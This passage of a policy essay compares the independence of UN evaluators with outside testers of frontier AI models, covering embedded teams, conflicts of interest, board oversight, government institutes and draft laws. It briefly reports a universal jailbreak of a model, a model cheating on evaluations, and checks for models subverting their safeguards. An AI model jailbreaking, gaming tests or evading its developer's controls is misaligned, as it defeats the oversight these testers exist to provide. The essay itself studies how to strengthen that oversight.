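METR does have one advantage over the examiners in that it can publish its findings, while their reports on individual banks are mostly confidential. An agency that can give orders may be able to fix a problem quietly, but METR has to rely on someone reading its report and putting pressure on the company. Redactions therefore weaken METR more than they would a bank examiner, because publication is nearly its only means of influence.

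### How close is too close?

METR's staff already knew people at AI companies long before the embedding began. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have "strong social ties" to people at these companies. METR also had its offices in a research centre that hosted some AI company staff. Gyges writes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR might have to withdraw under that standard.

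The objection is serious, but it also applies to METR's outside tests. Keeping the team out of Anthropic's offices would deprive it of a lot of knowledge while leaving most of the friendships intact. The case for embedding therefore seems stronger to the extent that the testers already know the developer's staff. It would be weaker for testers without such ties, because they would lose more of their distance from the developer.

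Daily contact can still weaken evaluators' independence. After several months, the six METR employees may have helped Anthropic's engineers with a problem, or come to like the manager whose decision they have to criticise. They may also start to accept the company's view of what is practical. Even honest evaluators may not notice this happening.

Rotation is the obvious remedy. American bank regulators usually move a large bank's lead examiner after about five years. METR could replace two of its six evaluators at Anthropic every four months, so each would spend a year there and four experienced people would remain at every handover. But METR names only about two dozen technical staff on its website, and six would be about a quarter of them. If nobody returned for a second year, METR would run out of people after about four years. It would need fewer people if evaluators moved on to OpenAI,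 but Anthropic may not want people who know its training methods to go straight to a competitor.

Rotation alone is also not enough, since it did not stop false reporting in Gujarat. Transluce's much shorter period of six weeks leaves little time for friendships to form, but also for learning how OpenAI works.

Dividing the work may be cheaper. Embedded staff would collect evidence and check facts, while colleagues who had never worked at the developer would decide what the evidence meant and sign the report. UNDP's regional advisers could work similarly, leaving the final judgement to the director. In AI, this arrangement would be impossible if the developer let only six people read the evidence, because the outside colleagues need to read it too.

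Fixing the question in advance would also leave less room for goodwill to influence the findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims by the developer. One claim Apollo will examine at OpenAI is that models have not attempted to subvert their safeguards during internal use. An evaluator who finds a clear attempt has to report that the claim is false, even if they like the people who made it. But a developer may leave out the claims it would find hardest to defend, so evaluators also need the freedom to add claims of their own to test.

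The prospect of a job at the organisation being assessed is a further risk. In 2002 the lead federal examiner at Riggs Bank in Washington went to work for the bank, which soon became the subject of a money-laundering scandal. Congress responded in 2004 by barring senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they had recently examined until a year after leaving the regulator. OpenAI has included conflict disclosures and cool-off periods in its protocols for embedded assessors. These safeguards matter more for embedded testers than for outside ones, because a developer can assess embedded testers as potential hires while they work beside its staff every day.

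## Who could protect AI testers as a governing body protects UN evaluators?

UNDP's evaluators can criticise its managers partly because the Executive Board is above both of them. AI testers have nobody in this position. Company boards and governments are the main candidates, and they differ in what they could do for a tester:

| Possible protector | Who appoints the tester | Who pays | Who receives the full report | Who can compel access |
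|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP's Executive Board | The Administrator, after consulting the Board | UNDP, from a budget the Board approves | The Board and the public | The Administrator, who answers to the Board |
| A committee of the developer's board | The company | The company | The committee | The board, through its authority over managers |
| British and American government institutes | The government | Taxpayers | The institute, which can share it with the developer | Nobody, because they test by agreement |
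| European Union (EU) | The developer | The developer or the tester's own funders | The EU's AI Office | The European Commission, for its own evaluations |
| California and New York | The developer, if it wants a tester | The developer or the tester's own funders | Whoever the contract names | Nobody |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft US law | The government | Presumably taxpayers | The government | The government |

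### Company boards and trusts

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord describes four layers of control. Each company runs safety controls, an internal team checks them, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

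On paper, this looks much like the UN arrangement. Directors can order a manager to produce a document, so an auditor who reports to them doesn't have to rely on the goodwill of the people under review.

In December, the companies each agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim to hold a meeting of the board committee by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so the committees may have little to read at that meeting. The companies also had about four weeks to find an auditor, which probably favours firms they already know.

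The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

A board committee would protect an auditor better if it also did the hiring. Since the Enron scandal, American law has required a listed company's audit committee, rather than its management, to appoint, pay and oversee the outside financial auditor. AI companies could adopt the same rule voluntarily. Managers would then find it harder to drop an auditor over a harsh report, although the directors would still represent shareholders who want the product to launch.

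Two developers have tried to reduce that pressure. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of its board. At OpenAI, the committee that will receive Transluce's unredacted findings belongs to a nonprofit foundation and can halt a release. But much of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so it too can lose money when a launch is delayed. Anthropic's trustees are more like the UN's member states in this respect, because they may not directly hold the company's stock. But they act mainly by choosing directors, which is a slow way to settle a dispute over a document a week before a launch.

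### What gives a government institute access?

Taxpayers fund the British AI Security Institute, so no developer can cut its budget. Its testing of GPT-5.5 in April 2026 showed the limits of that protection. After six hours of expert work, the institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any request its safeguards should block. OpenAI later said it had fixed the weakness, but the institute could not properly test the fix. Transformer argued that such testing is of limited use, especially if the company has no duty to listen to the testers.

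The institute that could not verify the fix was British, though people sometimes cite this as a failure of American government testing. It had money and skilled staff but no right to test the version that customers would get. Since the original attack took only six hours to find, a right to a short retest would have been a small burden on OpenAI. Testers might have needed longer to get around the repaired safeguards, but even a failed attempt would have been some evidence that the fix worked.

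The American institute, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and has also tested models by agreement. It has less protection from its own government than UNDP's evaluation office has from UNDP. In April 2026 the department had reportedly picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, as director. According to a report that Transformer cites, it dropped him during the hiring process, and it reportedly chose Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, instead. The department may have had good reasons, since Norm 5 would also raise questions about someone who had recently built the models under test. But a government that can change its choice so easily has a lot of influence over whoever gets the job.

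By November the institute had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. An informal reporting line is a problem even if nobody uses it to change a finding, because readers cannot see what is communicated through it. UNDP's evaluation director, by contrast, has a reporting line set out in a published policy.

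Governments also have their own reasons for wanting a particular result. By April 2026 the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and Anthropic was fighting the label in court. The National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model at the same time. The same government was therefore Anthropic's customer, its opponent in court and a tester of its models. Under these conditions, even an honest test may look like retaliation if the result is harsh, or like part of a settlement if it is mild.

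Access can also become a diplomatic favour. Transformer reports that central banks and intelligence agencies in other countries worried about falling behind because Anthropic had limited Mythos to American organisations and the British institute. Britain therefore had privileged access to lose if it annoyed Anthropic. METR faces similar pressure, although the British institute can survive without an invitation to test models and METR's testing programme might not.

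### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate models that could cause large-scale harm. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, but the Act still applies to its models.

Under the code, developers test these models themselves and have qualified, independent outside evaluators test them too. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or safer. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. Developers may not store or analyse the outside test runs without the evaluators' permission, which makes it harder to train a later model on the test questions.

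The developer picks the evaluator, then sends a report on the model's risks to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report includes any available reports from outside evaluators and justifies the choice of evaluator or the decision not to use one. This arrangement resembles the central office's quality check on UNDP's decentralized evaluations, and evidence from UN reports suggests that such a check leaves some of the bias in place.

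The Act gives the Commission a stronger power, similar to one held by UNDP's central office. The Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do it, demand access to the model and even its source code, and fine a developer that refuses. These enforcement powers were due to start on 2 August 2026. They are meant mainly for cases where the developer's own information is not enough or there are signs of a serious risk, so they do not guarantee a test before every release. Even if the Commission rarely uses them, they may make developers more careful about what they withhold from outside testers.

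Much depends on whom the AI Office accepts as independent. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* presents the results of a workshop on this question. A strict definition would exclude many of the people who know how to test these models, but under a loose one, a developer could hire a firm that gets most of its income from that developer.

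### State laws and bills in Congress

California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that covers how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's governor signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025. The amended version, which is closer to California's law, is due to take effect in January 2027 and will create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

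Neither law requires a developer to hire an outside tester or gives testers any right of access. A developer in California can comply by disclosing that no outside tester was involved. That disclosure is still useful because journalists and customers can ask about it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) finds that the most demanding state proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

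Three serious bills on frontier AI were before the US Congress in early December 2026, and none had become law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who does the testing:

| Bill | Who tests | Government's role in a release |
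|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies, before internal or external use | Sets safety standards and can block a model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Must approve each advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification organisations | Can block a dangerous model but sets no binding safety standards |

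The SAFE AI Act would do the most to replace a governing body. Its testers would not need a developer's invitation or money, and they could examine a model before the company's own staff used it. The break-in at Hugging Face began during such internal use. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the act's three sponsors, said "No industry gets to police itself" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The White House accord is based on nearly the opposite view.

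Most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months. At the pace of METR's tests in the second half of 2026, Anthropic alone would produce about ten more models before the new evaluators started work.

The evaluators would also work for the executive branch. That would protect them from developers, but not from a White House that wants informal reports or faster releases. Congress could add the protections UNDP gives its evaluation director, such as a single fixed term, limits on dismissal and the right to publish. The other two bills would keep the testers outside government, which would make them more independent of the White House but make the rules on who chooses and pays them more important.

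Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator who found certain kinds of imminent risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment.

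That last rule improves on existing contracts, because a developer could not keep the worst findings to itself. But the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Many important findings would fall well below this threshold, such as evidence that a company doesn't follow its own safety procedures. The bill would also override some state laws. Campaign groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) want Congress to leave stronger state rules alone and make independent audits compulsory.

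### Rules written by the testers

UNEG's norms come from the evaluators themselves, and AI testers have begun to write similar norms. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations that want to make independent AI evaluation more rigorous and credible. Transluce's *Governance* page says that Transluce founded and chairs the Forum, and dates the Forum's first standard, AEF-1, to 4 December 2025. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. In September 2026 the Forum published an open letter on embedded evaluators, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*.

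AEF-1 already has a harsh critic. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, goes through its rules on conflicts of interest and finds gaps in most of them. The rules cover much of the same ground as UNEG's:

| Subject | UNEG norms and standards | AI Evaluator Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | No direct responsibility for the subject, in the past or expected soon | AEF-1 checks employment, but Bak-Coleman says it misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers |
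| Ownership | The central office sits outside management | AEF-1 requires disclosure of ownership by a competitor but does not expressly bar a competitor's control; the letter rules out ownership or governance by frontier developers |
| Money | The agency provides adequate and predictable funds | AEF-1 requires disclosure of financial dependence; the letter rules out other significant business with developers and any payment that depends on the findings |
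| Personal ties | A general rule on conflicts of interest | AEF-1 is too lenient on family, friends and colleagues, according to Bak-Coleman |
| Publication | The head of evaluation decides, without undue influence | The letter calls for full editorial control by the evaluator |
| Future work | Evaluators must not risk their careers by reporting honestly | AEF-1 cannot remove the pressure of future access, according to Bak-Coleman |

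Norm 5 is stricter than AEF-1 on some job offers, because it covers roles that a person expects to take up soon. The Forum is more specific about money, while UNEG says little about payments from the organisation under evaluation because every UN evaluator receives them.

Bak-Coleman illustrates the gaps with an invented family. A brother and sister start an AI company with their father's money. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is testing the company's model, his sister offers him a job at four times his salary. The example is far-fetched, but each tie could plausibly occur on its own in such a small field.

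Some of the criticism is about who the testers are. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, notes that METR board member Rajiv Dattani was a founding adviser at Transluce, and that the head of another evaluation group, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. These facts show that the field is close-knit and that some of its members come from the industry, but not that anyone has softened a report. UN evaluators would look similarly close-knit on such a list, since they move between agencies and review one another's offices.

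The objection about future access is the most serious, and better drafting could not fix it, because AEF-1 sets rules for testers and cannot make a developer invite a critical one back. UNEG alone has the same limitation. Its norms protect UNDP's evaluators mainly because the Executive Board approved a policy that puts them into practice. AEF-1 would gain similar force if a board committee wrote it into the auditor's contract, or if a regulator accepted only tests that met it.

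### Rules written by developers

Developers have published guidance too. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes practices for using outside assessments "where appropriate" to confirm a developer's claims or to add expertise and independent methods. The developer decides when an assessment is appropriate. *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), which OpenAI released in May, gives evaluators guidance on testing capabilities and safeguards and on producing valid results.

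METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating showed that good methods matter, and OpenAI knows a lot about testing its own models. But the guidance is about what makes a good evaluator, while the AI Evaluator Forum's letter is mostly about what developers should allow, so each side has mainly written duties for the other. UNEG's text sets rules for both evaluators and the agency that employs them. A joint document would be more useful if it matched each duty on one side with a duty on the other. For example, a tester would have to document its methods, and the developer would have to provide the final model and enough time to use them.

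Governments are also involved through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026). Its ten members include Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan and Kenya, and their mix of interests makes it look a little like a UN board. But it works on measurement methods and cannot order a developer to do anything.

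### Who would check the testers?

Peer reviews like UNEG's are one way to check whether anyone follows a written standard. They examine an evaluation office as an institution, so they can reveal a weak reporting line that no single evaluation would.

The AI Evaluator Forum could manage something similar. If a panel of three reviewed each of its twelve members every three years, the Forum would conduct four reviews a year and need twelve reviewers, one from each member. The panels could read contracts, ask what access developers had refused, and compare drafts with published reports. Developers would have to agree to this, since much of that material is confidential under their contracts.

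Peer review would do less about friendships and shared beliefs, because the reviewers might all consider the same conflict of interest normal. It would help to add a financial auditor or a nuclear inspector to each panel and to publish the reviews with the tester's reply.

*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, goes further and proposes a single body to accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. Combining these roles would make the body powerful, because a tester that lost its accreditation could also lose its income. The clearinghouse would therefore need rules on who appoints its leaders and how a tester can appeal.

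Financial auditing already has such a body. After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects audit firms and can discipline them. Public companies and brokers pay for it through compulsory fees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members and approves its budget. Its inspectors found serious deficiencies in nearly half of the audits they examined in 2023. They tend to choose riskier audits, so the overall rate is probably lower, but the figure suggests that auditors still make many mistakes even when they know their work may be inspected.

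An inspector of AI testers would have a harder job. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that a model's answers vary by chance and that the access a tester receives shapes its whole method. To tell whether a result came from carelessness or chance, the inspector would need the original model and the tester's records. Getting them would again require the developer's cooperation or a law.

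### Would the protector be neutral?

UN governing bodies are not neutral either, since their members include both donors and recipients of aid. But the 36 states on UNDP's Executive Board have different enough interests that no single government can easily suppress a report. A national AI regulator answers to one government. If that government wants its companies to win a race with China, or depends on them for military software, nobody inside it has a strong reason to object when a report is suppressed.

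Having several protectors would reduce this risk. A developer that sells in Europe and America may answer to the European Commission, an American regulator and its own board committee, and a finding that one of them wanted to ignore could still reach the others. The protectors would need to share confidential reports, which governments may resist when a model has military uses. Developers would also have more tests to support, though regulators could limit this burden by accepting one another's tests if they met a common standard.

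### Are there enough testers?

Requiring every developer to have an outside tester may take more testers than exist. Six companies signed the White House accord. If each wanted a team of six, like the one METR has at Anthropic, they would need 36 people, more than all the technical staff METR lists. New firms would probably fill the gap, and a company under a deadline may prefer one that asks few questions. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public.

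The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal AI rules and found that its most important requirements, including third-party audits, depend on methods that don't yet exist. The institute also argues that some of the duties have to come before others, although the blueprint presents them as a list.

The EU's code lets a developer go without an outside evaluator if it has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified one, such as searching early through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. This exception is sensible while testers are scarce, but a developer could abuse it by offering terms that no good tester would accept. The AI Office could guard against this by asking who applied and why the developer turned them down.

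Compulsory testing may increase the supply of testers, since companies invest in skills that the law requires customers to buy. But this could take years. Congress or a state could first give existing testers the right to examine the final model and require developers to report any request they refuse. These rules would need few new testers and no new methods. Lawmakers could make full audits compulsory later, once there are enough people to do them well.
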